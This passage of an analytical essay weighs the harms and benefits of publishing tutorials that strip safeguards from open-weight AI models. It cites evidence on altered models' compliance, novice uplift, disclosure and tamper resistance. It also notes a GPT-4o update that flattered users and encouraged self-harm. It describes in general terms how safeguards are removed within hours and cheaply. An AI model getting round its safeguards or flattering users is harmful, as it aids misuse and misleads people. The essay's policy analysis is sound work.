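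Seven years later, people still disagree about the staged release of GPT-2. The commentator Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, sees it as a publicity routine and complains that Anthropic repeated it in 2026 by restricting its Mythos model and then selling it with some guardrails added. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who said in 2019 that the staged release was not particularly useful because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a useful precedent. The Decoder considers the restriction of Mythos better founded because Anthropic could point to thousands of serious software vulnerabilities that the model had found. Jack Clark was at OpenAI in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic. His essay, quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), reflects that one can be right about what is coming and still misjudge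 when. By then, Willison notes, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

Nine months without known misuse could mean that the delay worked or that there was never much to fear. The case is also hard to apply to tutorials. OpenAI published a paper but withheld the finished model, and anyone who wanted to copy GPT-2 had to pay to train it. Code left out of a tutorial is much easier to rebuild. Madhavapeddy's AI agents could work out an exploit from little more than a rumour, and a coding agent may be able to write a missing script from a good description. If so, an author would also have to leave out part of the description for the omission to matter, which would make the work harder for other researchers to check.

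### Objections

If every university course leaves out its code and every hobbyist keeps posting, a malicious reader loses nothing, and honest readers end up learning from the people who worry least about misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that authors should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than how much difference one more publication makes. This rule is sensible where each author might otherwise use the others as an excuse to publish. It is less useful if some authors would reject any such rule, as Weidmann presumably would. Several groups held back their replicas of GPT-2 for months although no law required it, which gives the rule some support. But they were a handful of organisations that could afford to train large models, whereas thousands of people can remove safeguards on an ordinary computer. Restraint is most likely to work for a new method that only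 a few groups know.

Another worry is that the people who control access will be biased or slow. Bostrom himself cautions that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and he quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders whose power comes mainly from access to secrets. Even well-meant secrecy can keep a mistake from being corrected. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise, and a journal let them publish without the genetic sequence. Lewis and colleagues recount that this limited how many other groups could work on a countermeasure. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original claims about the sequence and the antitoxins. A company that sells AI safety testing could make a similarly mistaken claim about a safeguard, and nobody could correct it without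 the code.

An author can withhold code without a committee by leaving it out, but somebody has to decide who may see it on request. One working example comes from Microsoft researchers, who found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the screening systems of DNA-synthesis companies missed them. They worked confidentially with those companies and others on a fix, and described the weakness in *Science* in October 2025, after the companies had widely adopted the fix. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, holds the sensitive data and code. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of experts reviews each request. The material is tiered by hazard, and the arrangement provides for its release once the risk subsides. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the programme. This answers some of the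 worry about slowness and self-interest, because the company that made the discovery no longer controls access to the material. The arrangement would do less for a hobbyist with no affiliation, and few tutorial authors can endow a non-profit.

Critics also say that secrecy hides weak safeguards from the people who buy products built on them, but an author can tell buyers how weak the safeguards are without publishing the code that disables them. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only simple remedy was to replace the whole system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. A landlord needed to know that any tenant could make a master key, but did not need the instructions. Similarly, a hospital choosing an open-weight model needs to know how often the model complies with harmful requests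 once its safeguards are disabled, and how much money and skill it took to disable them. The hospital also needs a reason to believe these findings, particularly if the developer disputes them, so somebody independent has to run the code and vouch for the result, as MLCommons allows authorised auditors to do.

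## Whether a tutorial gives anyone something they lacked

People who would withhold runnable instructions assume that the instructions let someone do harm who otherwise couldn't, while advocates of open publication assume that anyone who wants an unguarded model already has one. They disagree about three quantities. "Added access" is the number of people who have an unguarded model only because of the tutorial. The "malicious share" is the fraction of those people who intend harm. "Added harm" is the harm each malicious user can do beyond what other tools would have allowed. The product of the three is a rough estimate of the harm to expect from publishing, and it is close to zero if any one of them is.

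### Two tutorials, with invented numbers

Suppose one tutorial explains how to alter a two-year-old model, and people have already posted dozens of altered copies of it. Another covers a model released this week, and nobody has posted an altered copy yet. All figures below are invented, and the malicious share and the added harm stay the same so that only access varies.

| | Old model | New release, before anyone posts an altered copy | New release, after someone does |
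|---|---|---|---|
| People who follow the tutorial to the end | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Share who would otherwise have no unguarded version of that model | 0.5% | 80% | 0.5% |
| **Added access** | 10 people | 400 people | 2.5 people |
| **Malicious share** | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| **Added harm**, per malicious person per week | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **Expected harm per week** | $10 | $400 | $2.50 |

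The tutorial on the new release has a quarter as many readers as the old model's tutorial but does forty times as much expected harm, because most of its readers had no other way to get what it gave them. This difference lasts only until somebody posts an altered copy of the model. Weidmann altered Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. At $400 a week, the expected harm over 90 minutes is less than $4, and hardly anyone would have finished the tutorial by then. The old model's tutorial, at $10 a week, does more expected harm than that over a year.

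So the length of the gap matters more than the age of the model. The gap may be an hour or two for a popular model of ordinary size, but it could be much longer for a model that is too large for hobbyists to handle or has a new safeguard that known methods do not defeat. Hadley reports in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center that removal gets harder as models grow, although people have stripped large open-weight systems within days of release.

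The table counts only the tutorial's own readers, but some of them share what they make. If one of the 500 posts the first working copy, and 20,000 people download it in a week when they would otherwise have had nothing, the tutorial gives access to 20,000 more people that week instead of 400. The table also leaves out readers who reuse the method on later models. Both effects favour withholding the tutorial. On the other side, people determined to do harm are the most likely to look for another route, so the malicious share is probably lower among readers who depended on the tutorial than among all its readers.

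The dollar figure is the most uncertain. A thousand dollars a week might be about right for a petty fraudster who gets better scripts. If an unguarded model could give real help with a weapon, the figure would be larger, but nobody can say with confidence by how much, and giving access to even 2.5 more people might be too many.

### What an unguarded model adds

Tech Against Terrorism tested this more directly than most. For its pilot, Hadley's team listed 152 ways people could misuse AI for terrorism, chose 26, and graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of which were open-weight. Each test was a single question with no second attempt. The team worded each question three ways, stating a wish to cause harm, giving no reason, or claiming to be doing research. Two of the models were altered versions that third parties had posted on public repositories, and they complied with 89% and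 100% of the requests.

Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals. If each model received about the same number of questions, the 25 unaltered models fully refused about 61% of the time, so roughly four in ten first attempts got something other than a full refusal. Removing the safeguards raised that to nine or ten in ten. The difference is big for somebody who gives up after one refusal but smaller for somebody prepared to lie, because changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

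Hadley calls all his figures lower bounds, since real users ask again when a model refuses. He is right that the figures understate how often a persistent person would get help. But persistence makes a difference only with models that still refuse, so repeated attempts would probably narrow the gap in compliance between altered and unaltered models, and that gap is what people gain from a tutorial.

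The team also tested the objection that everything is on the internet anyway. It ran equivalent web searches with an AI agent, assembled what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and graded how much further the model's answer went. About a third of responses gave real assistance beyond an ordinary search. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models produced at least one answer that went further than the public sources, and nine produced accurate content that someone could act on. Hadley does not report the two altered models separately here, but even if both are in each group, at least 13 of the 15 and seven of the nine had their safeguards in place. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can add something to a search engine, but much weaker evidence that people need to alter the chatbot first.

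How much removing safeguards adds also depends on the subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, so removal would make a large difference there. It would make less difference for requests on avoiding detection, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations, because the models already complied with about two-thirds of them. Hadley cites a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Removing them would therefore do little to increase its compliance with such requests.

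Testing a model with single questions doesn't measure whether a person could carry out the instructions, notice an error in them or recover from a failed attempt. It also doesn't cover the long exchanges that worry Hadley most. An altered model might differ more from an unaltered one over a month of these exchanges than over one question.

In 2023, Anjali Gopal and colleagues organised a hackathon in which participants tried to find out how to obtain and release the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. They put openly malicious questions to Meta's Llama 2 and to a version that the organisers had altered to remove its safeguards. The ordinary model usually refused, while the altered one gave some participants nearly all the key information. The hackathon had no comparison group restricted to the internet, so it could not show whether the altered model gave participants more than they could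 have found online. Participants also announced their intentions to the ordinary model, which a real attacker would have no reason to do. When participants got stuck, the organisers sometimes questioned the altered model themselves to see whether it could have supplied the missing piece, but a novice would not have known what to ask. The organisers were mainly concerned about future models, and the experiment came too early to settle that concern but was not wrong to raise it.

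### Trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) later added the missing comparison. The study gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

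So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. People with AI tended to get further before they failed, and those of them who kept attending did significantly better at growing cells. Both groups nevertheless named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone do lab work taught them more than reading a chatbot's description of it.

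The effect was much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices answered hard biology questions and wrote code for biological problems, using either several AI models or only the internet. Their accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to more than 17% with it. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose between three and four times. The design was also looser than Hong's, because the ten participants without a scientific background alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order, and only the 47 who did the coding and long problem-solving tasks were randomly assigned.

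One of Zhang and Knight's tasks, a long virology problem, bears on tutorials because all the participants received the research paper that described the central technique. Those with AI scored 0.53 and those without it scored 0.58, which is no real difference. An error in the task's instructions makes the result less reliable, but it makes sense that a model is less useful to somebody who already has the right document.

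The same experiment suggests that safeguards were not holding the novices back. Of the participants with AI, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty getting past them, so removing a model's safeguards would have made very little difference for questions like these. But the participants were working through test questions and did not need to tell a model that they wanted to hurt anybody. Some newer closed models, such as Fable 5, are also stricter. As closed models become harder to misuse, an altered open-weight model becomes more valuable to someone whose requests they refuse, even if it has not improved.

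A gap between written work and laboratory work recurs in this research. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls the laboratory evidence mixed and adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Hands-on trials before Hong's were very small. One, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), asked Los Alamos National Laboratory staff with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a test peptide. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects.

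All of these results are also getting old. Hong's volunteers finished in August 2025, and going by CAISI's figures, a person who alters a good open-weight model today probably has a better assistant than any the volunteers used. The trials therefore don't set an upper limit on the added harm. They do suggest that in 2025 it was modest for a novice who had to work with cells and reagents, but already substantial for work done on a computer. Fraud and hacking are mostly computer work, though a biology test is only indirect evidence about them.

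### When software flaws become public

Computer security has better data on whether people already had the information, because companies can count attacks before and after the details of a flaw come out. The number of attackers who appear afterwards is a rough measure of how many people had lacked those details.

*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013) used intrusion detection alerts from 960 firms, all clients of one American security company. It compared flaws disclosed to the public immediately with flaws first reported to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Attacks on the immediately disclosed flaws spread about 12 days sooner and reached slightly more firms, but total attack volume was about 3.6% lower. The paper also reports that immediate disclosure raised a firm's risk of a first attack on any given day by 49.7%, but that figure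 is the raw coefficient from the statistical model, and converting it in the usual way gives about 64%.

The journal version, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), finds no difference in total attack volume, but still finds that attacks on fully disclosed flaws started earlier and spread more widely. In an article for the LSE's business blog, Mitra and Ransbotham explain that these attacks also ended sooner, presumably because defenders hurried to put countermeasures in place. They do not conclude that limited disclosure is better. But the firms they studied were all paying for protection, and they suspect that attackers may have moved on to firms that were not.

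An unchanged total suggests that attackers have limited time and that publicity changes what they spend it on. Similarly, a tutorial on a new release might create few new users of unguarded models and mostly move existing users from an older model to a better one. The number of people with an unguarded model would then grow little, but each user could do more harm with a better model.

Ransbotham and Mitra studied public disclosure whether or not it came with code. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software and found 18 flaws that a few attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before public disclosure. Attacks on 15 of them had hit fewer than 1,000 of those computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks on these flaws grew up to 100,000-fold.

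This is evidence against Hobbs's argument that rogues already know, because although some knew about these 18 flaws, many more evidently did not. Still, the largest increase isn't typical, and a before-and-after comparison without a control group can't show how much of the growth disclosure caused. Some of these flaws might have spread through criminal markets anyway. Antivirus companies also learn what to look for once a flaw is public, which can make attacks easier to count, although Bilge and Dumitras reduced this problem by checking old download records.

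The evidence closest to runnable instructions is about exploit code. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* covers almost 60,000 flaws published between 2017 and 2020, with data from nearly 500 organisations. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, attackers used 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups, so attackers used about one in five of the flaws with public code and about one in forty of the others. Among the flaws attackers used, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity, spread over six times as many organisations. When code came out before the patch, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier than when the patch came first. Organisations also took an average of ten days longer to repair those flaws.

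Kenna sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first, and it commissioned the analysis from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. The analysts say they ruled out every other explanation for the 98 days, but they tested only whether early code had led to faster repair or faster detection. Exploit writers and attackers both prefer flaws that are easy to use and present on many machines, and sometimes the public code is a copy of what attackers are already using. So the 15-fold difference is probably well above the true effect of publishing code. An effect of zero would still be surprising, because the timing also suggests that published code helps attackers.

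Newer data show that published knowledge can stay useful for years. The Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024) draws on more than 8.6 million observations of attack activity. Half of the flaws that attackers ever use are first attacked within about 139 days of publication, and 38% of current attempts target flaws more than ten years old. Old instructions keep working on software that hasn't been updated, and a downloaded model never updates itself.

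These studies measure what happens when a secret becomes public, or when code appears for a flaw that had none, so they do not show the effect of yet another explanation of a method that has been on GitHub since 2024. They do give good reason to expect that the first public attack on a new safeguard will have many more users than the handful who knew of it before. An exploit also attacks someone else's machine as soon as it works, whereas a person who has altered a model on a laptop has not yet harmed anyone.

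### The stolen Kias

How-to videos on car theft have reached people with no skill. From 2021, videos showing how to start certain Kia and Hyundai cars without the key spread from Milwaukee across the United States, mostly through TikTok. The cars lacked an electronic immobiliser, which stops an engine from starting unless it detects the right key. Nearly all other makers' 2015 models had one as standard, but only about a quarter of Kia's and Hyundai's did, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses American insurers' claims. Theft claims for the two makes rose more than tenfold between early 2020 and early 2023.

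The weakness had existed for a decade, and professional thieves could have known about it throughout. Other makes went through the same pandemic and changes in policing without a comparable rise in thefts. The new factor was that teenagers knew the trick and had seen people like themselves do it. The insurance data cannot show how much of the rise came from the instructions and how much from the boasting, since the same videos contained both, and news coverage spread the idea further. Even so, this is a very clear example of easy instructions creating new offenders.

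The comparison with the Kia theft videos carries over to AI only in part. Every new thief had to learn the technique, so the videos gave people access they had lacked. With an open-weight model, one skilled person can remove the safeguards and thousands can download the result. A stolen car is also an immediate reward, while an unguarded model is useful only to someone who has a crime in mind and can carry out the rest of it. The videos and tutorials may be more alike in the attention they attract. Many of the teenagers had probably never thought of stealing a car until they saw a video, and a popular tutorial could likewise reach people who had not known to look for unguarded models. The tutorial would then have added access for them, even though they could already have found copies with a short search.

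### Who is looking

There is little evidence about what share of users are malicious. NPR's two examples, from a pro-ISIS chat room and a cybercrime forum, show that some people with bad intentions want such models, but not how many do or whether they got anything useful. The forum example is weak evidence that people who only want the resulting model have little reason to work through a tutorial, because the advice there was to use Weidmann's automated tool.

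Tech Against Terrorism tracks incidents, and Hadley's article for the Combating Terrorism Center reports more than 30 cases in which people used AI as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. The cases involve at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. The total covers AI tools in general, so it doesn't show how many plotters used an altered model, and AI did not necessarily make those deaths possible. Hadley also notes that arrests and prosecutions lag behind events by months or years.

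The count still gives a rough sense of scale. Sokhansanj found 43.1 million recorded downloads of altered models. If one download in ten represents a separate person, and all of the 30 or so known plotters used an altered model, which is surely an overestimate, then plotters make up about seven in every million users. Including undetected plots would raise that figure, and including fraudsters, whom the tracker does not count, would raise it much more. The figure of one in a thousand in the table above could be reasonable for all crime but is probably far too high for terrorism.

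An experiment could test whether a tutorial gives people access they lacked, without helping anyone do harm. Researchers would give volunteers with no relevant background a list of harmless questions that an open-weight model refuses, and ask them to get a version that answers. Half would receive a tutorial and half only a search engine, and each group would try an old model and one released that morning. On the old model, the search engine group would probably finish first, because finding a copy with the safeguards already removed takes less time than following a tutorial. The result for the new model is harder to predict because it would depend on how quickly someone posted such a copy.

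## Whether publication leads to a repair when weights cannot be recalled

A tutorial could do more good than harm if it led somebody to fix the weakness it describes, even if it also gave some malicious readers a model they lacked. This argument has been the main defence of disclosure in computer security since the days of Bugtraq. It depends on how the people responsible for a flaw respond to publicity, which researchers have measured for software.

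### Pressure on software vendors

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, which hosted Bugtraq. They estimated that public disclosure made a vendor with an unpatched flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. An earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), put the increase at 137%, about the same, and calculated that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. If the chance of a patch stayed constant from day to day, the 137% and 29-day figures would both fit a drop in the average wait from about 50 days to 21.

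Vendors also patched flaws faster when they were severe or when CERT/CC had handled them. The 2006 version suggests that CERT/CC had better communication with vendors and that its analysis helped them. If so, a competent intermediary also speeds up repairs, as publicity does.

The size of the effect is open to question. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog that reanalyses software data, plotted how long the flaws in the researchers' data went unpatched and found no support for the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. One possible reason is that people kept the most serious flaws private and vendors fixed those first. Unlike a simple plot, a statistical model can adjust for severity, but its result then depends on how good the adjustment is. The data also date from 2001 to 2003, before fixed deadlines such as Project Zero's were common.

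In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu treat the disclosure deadline as a tool that a body such as CERT/CC can use to influence how quickly and how well a vendor patches. This work assumes the vendor can write a patch once it has a reason to.

### Firesheep

The best evidence that an easy tool can achieve what papers could not comes from 2010. At the time, many websites encrypted only the login page. After login, the browser identified the user with a cookie, a short piece of text that it sent unencrypted with every request. Anyone on the same open wireless network could copy the cookie and use the account. That October, the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free browser add-on that let people do this from a simple sidebar. Writing as codebutler in *Firesheep, a day later*, he counted more than 129,000 downloads in just over a day.

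Specialists already knew about the weakness. Papers and tools had covered it since at least 2004, and programmers had released more tools in 2007, 2008 and 2009, the last aimed at Facebook. Butler and his co-presenter Ian Gallagher recalled that each tool got some press coverage but very little changed afterward, because most of the tools' users were technically skilled.

This time some sites moved quickly. codebutler and Gallagher reported in *Firesheep, three weeks later* that GitHub, Dropbox and two other services had taken steps to protect their users. Hotmail had introduced full encryption, but users had to find the setting and turn it on. Dark Reading's *New 'Always use HTTPS' setting the next step toward default HTTPS* (2011) records that Facebook offered a similar option in January 2011 and Twitter followed in March. Twitter made encryption the default about a year later, which iTnews'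 *Twitter now HTTPS by default* presented as saving users from Firesheep.

Facebook took longer, needing more than two and a half years to apply a well-known remedy to a website it controlled. It began switching North American users to encryption by default in November 2012 and finished switching everyone else in July 2013. Facebook's *Secure browsing by default* (2013) explains some of the delay. Outside developers were given 150 days to upgrade the applications that ran inside Facebook's pages. Setting up an encrypted connection could also add 600 milliseconds for a user in Jakarta, so the company built equipment closer to its users.

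Schwartz (2012), in *Facebook Adopts Secure Web Pages By Default*, credits Firesheep "in large part" for the general move to encryption. But Gmail had made the change in January 2010, before Firesheep existed, and a member of the US Federal Trade Commission had publicly urged other companies to do the same. Facebook also had a more urgent reason. By 5 January 2011, its security team had discovered that Tunisian internet providers were recording users' passwords during the uprising there, according to Alexis Madrigal's account in *The Atlantic*, quoted in al-bab's *Tunisia and Facebook* (2011). Facebook introduced its encryption option that month. The fixes that came within three weeks at smaller companies are much harder to explain without Firesheep.

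An advocate of runnable tutorials can fairly cite Firesheep, which led companies to fix a flaw after six years of papers and harder-to-use tools had failed to do so. But the fix already existed, each company could apply it to all its users, and those users were the people at risk and could complain or leave.

### A card that nobody could patch quickly

A weakness in millions of plastic cards is harder to repair than one on a website. NXP, a Dutch chip maker, had sold the MIFARE Classic contactless chip since 1995. London's Oyster card, the Dutch national travel card (the OV-chipkaart) and many building passes used it. In March 2008, researchers led by Bart Jacobs at Radboud University Nijmegen worked out how to break its security.

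Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) says it told the Dutch government and NXP immediately and in confidence. The researchers held back the details, sent NXP their article in June, and planned to publish it in October. In July NXP asked a court in Arnhem to forbid publication, arguing that criminals would use the article to break into buildings and travel without paying.

The court refused NXP's request for an injunction on 18 July. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* sets out the court's reasons. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects publishing research as freedom of expression, so NXP had to demonstrate convincingly that a pressing social need justified a ban. The court found that the university had acted with due care and that people could protect themselves better if they knew about the defects. It held NXP responsible for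 any damage, because NXP had made a deficient chip. SecureIDNews' *Dutch court denies NXP injunction* (2008) quotes the court as saying that the case required "a balancing of interests".

The court's reasoning about damage is the least convincing part of its ruling, because a bad lock and published instructions for opening it can both contribute to a burglary. The ruling was also preliminary, and it concerned a scientific article that its authors had agreed to hold back for seven months. Somebody who posts a finished tool without warning anyone would have a weaker claim to have taken due care.

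NXP said replacing the chip would take some customers months and others years, and it was right. American Banker's *Oyster System Still Secure, Agency Contends* reports that Transport for London at first saw no need to replace its cards. NXP's new replacement chip was not yet available in volume, and the stronger one it already sold cost much more. In *Hacking Mifare Transport Cards*, Schneier noted that the agency promised to switch off any cloned card within 24 hours, which would hurt the innocent owner more than the thief. He thought companies that used the chip in building passes faced a far more serious problem.

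Publication in October prompted a deadline. ITSO, which oversees transport smartcards in Britain, ordered operators to stop issuing MIFARE Classic cards after 2009 and to withdraw them all by the end of 2016, according to Electronic Payments International. NFC Times reports that Transport for London also changed its mind, chose the more expensive chip and planned to start with over a million passes for pensioners. The upgrade was still under way in April 2010 (SecureIDNews, 2010).

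The Dutch moved more slowly. The trade publication Computable reported that the research institute TNO had advised the card's operator, Trans Link Systems, that the chip would need replacing eventually but not urgently. The transport ministry had some leverage because local transport companies wanted to stop accepting paper tickets. Royal Holloway's *Migration Plan Review for the Dutch OV-Chipkaart* (2010) explains that the ministry first required an approved plan for replacing the chip. The new cards did not improve security straight away. Trans Link confirmed to Computable (2010) that it could switch on the stronger encryption only once enough travellers carried them.

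After further hacks, parliament demanded an account of the risks, and the operator, Trans Link Systems, delivered *Rapport 'Fraude met de OV-chipkaart'* (2011). One member complained, in a parliamentary record on the government site Officiële Bekendmakingen, that nearly ten million cards were in circulation and that Trans Link had still not chosen a new chip three years after the first hack.

Disclosure therefore led to a repair even though nobody could patch the cards, but it took years. The repair was possible because the operators owned the ticket gates and could eventually refuse the old cards. Nobody has similar control over an old open-weight model on someone's laptop, and a person who wants a model without safeguards has good reason to keep the old one.

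### What a later release can repair

In April 2025, OpenAI returned to the previous version of its closed model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss because users already have copies, and people were downloading the larger version more than three million times a month. OpenAI can only build its next open-weight model differently.

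*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews two ways of doing this. The first is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that a model stripped of its refusals can provide less of it. In a 2025 experiment, O'Brien and other researchers filtered out material related to biological weapons. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the resulting model contained significantly less knowledge of the subject. Such models have withstood thousands of steps of further training (each a small adjustment of the weights) meant to restore the knowledge. The filter also discarded many harmless documents.

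Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole area of science. It has done little to prevent toxic language or to make models refuse harmful requests, and one version tried on gpt-oss was ineffective. It may also be a poor fit for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Users can also supply the missing knowledge themselves. O'Brien's filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or paper containing the answer.

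The second approach, tamper resistance, trains a model so that later changes to its weights do not easily restore harmful behaviour. Developers of these methods often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers attack them, even the best fail within several hundred training steps, and the longer-lasting methods tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make the work burdensome. Even that may not be achievable, since thousands of steps can take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

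After a repair of the first kind, a reader could still use an existing tutorial to remove the refusals from a filtered model, but the resulting model would give less help with biology. The tutorial would be about as useful as before for fraud or harassment, which depend on general skills that no developer would filter out.

### What prompted the research

Published findings appear to have been enough to start work on models that resist the removal of their safeguards. Researchers showed in 2023 that further training could undo a model's safety training, and others were designing models to resist it that same year, before the abliteration paper and well before the automated tools. To explain why the work is needed, Casper and colleagues cite experiments of this kind and the thousands of altered models on Hugging Face. Tutorials and tools helped to create those models, so they may have made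 the work more urgent.

Competent attacks by outside researchers then deflated the claims of tamper resistance, but those researchers did not need a lesson for beginners.

Specialists had also known for years about the weakness Firesheep exploited, so perhaps developers will ignore the papers until beginners can embarrass them. Beginners have had automated removal tools since 2025, yet in March 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile training before release.

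Two differences probably explain the weaker response. First, websites in 2010 could turn on encryption that already worked, while AI developers have no comparable remedy. Publicity is better at getting a company to adopt a solution quickly than at producing one. Second, Firesheep put a site's own customers at risk. When someone strips a model's safeguards, the victims are usually other people, and many of the developer's users may welcome the change. Even a developer that responded could lose users to one that didn't. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

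Public pressure could still lead developers to filter their data or test for tampering before release, but that pressure does not have to come from a runnable tutorial.

### Who is delayed

Withholding has drawbacks even if publishing leads to little repair. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyzes them mathematically, though for the release of AI models rather than tutorials. A developer can keep a model under controlled access, give it to selected defenders first and release it later, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions. Commey compares these options by their total benefit to society minus the harm, counting later years for less.

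Commey's model has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal the weights or use a rival's model. Defenders are the many people who protect systems, often with few resources. Opportunistic attackers have little skill or money, and their numbers grow as access gets easier. For the first two groups, Commey measures delay as the time until they obtain an adequate substitute for the withheld AI model. The last column below applies the same measure to a tutorial.

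| Group | Wait if a developer withholds the model | Wait if an author withholds a tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | About 1.05 years on average | Almost none, since they can remove safeguards themselves |
| Defenders | About 1.43 years on average | Short for specialists, longer for beginners |
| Opportunistic attackers | No figure; most have no substitute | Depends on whether an altered copy is available |

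Commey assumes that a group's chance of finding a substitute stays constant over time. If the average wait is 1/λ years, the chance that the group still lacks one after *t* years is e^(−λt). Immediate release adds that much to the group's chance of having the capability by then. With the waits in the table, release adds 39 percentage points after one year for sophisticated adversaries, 50 for defenders, and almost 100 for opportunistic attackers with no other route.

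Withholding a model therefore backfires most clearly when a state adversary already has an equivalent one. Withholding then deprives defenders without delaying that adversary, and can be justified only by the misuse and lasting harm it prevents elsewhere. Commey cites Hugging Face as a deprived defender. After the July 2026 attack on its systems, it had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial models refused to process the attackers' commands, so its staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines.

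Withholding does best when opportunistic misuse is severe and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes. Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanent controlled access was best in 18.3% of them, open weights with safeguards in 43.6%, release to defenders first in 31.3%, and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most.

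Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the argument rather than estimating them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities. Widening the ranges raised the share for controlled access to 32.3%, and narrowing them cut it to 7.7%. The assumed benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, changed the ranking at least as much as the speed of substitution did. The model also assumes that each group searches independently, so it cannot represent a single leak that gives everyone access on the same day.

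Commey's treatment of removable safeguards is the part that applies best to tutorials. In the main example, safeguards on open weights deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though skilled users can remove them. An easy removal method lowers that figure. If it fell to about 42% and everything else in the example stayed the same, open weights with safeguards would become worse than controlled access. Legitimate users would also meet fewer refusals, which would offset part of the loss. People who want developers to keep publishing weights still have a reason to care how easily beginners can remove the safeguards. If altered copies of a popular model already appear within hours, the deterrent may be well below 62%, and one more tutorial will hardly change it.

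The model's treatment of a head start also applies to reporting first. Giving defenders early access helps only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and τ the length of the head start in years, the chance of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

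In Commey's main example, the best head start is 1.72 years and succeeds about 72% of the time. With slow defenders and fast adversaries, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time. For already downloaded copies of a model, the repair rate μ is zero, so there is no chance of a repair however long the author waits to publish.

A report can still help while the weights are private. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service eleven days before publishing the weights. Suppose a researcher had reported a weakness on the first day, and a repair took 30 days on average with the same kind of random timing. Unless Moonshot postponed the release, it would have had about a 31% chance of finishing the repair before the weights went out. Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI published the weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss on the day they announced each model, so an outsider who first saw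 the model that day had no time to report a weakness before the release.

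## Whether learners need to remove safeguards themselves

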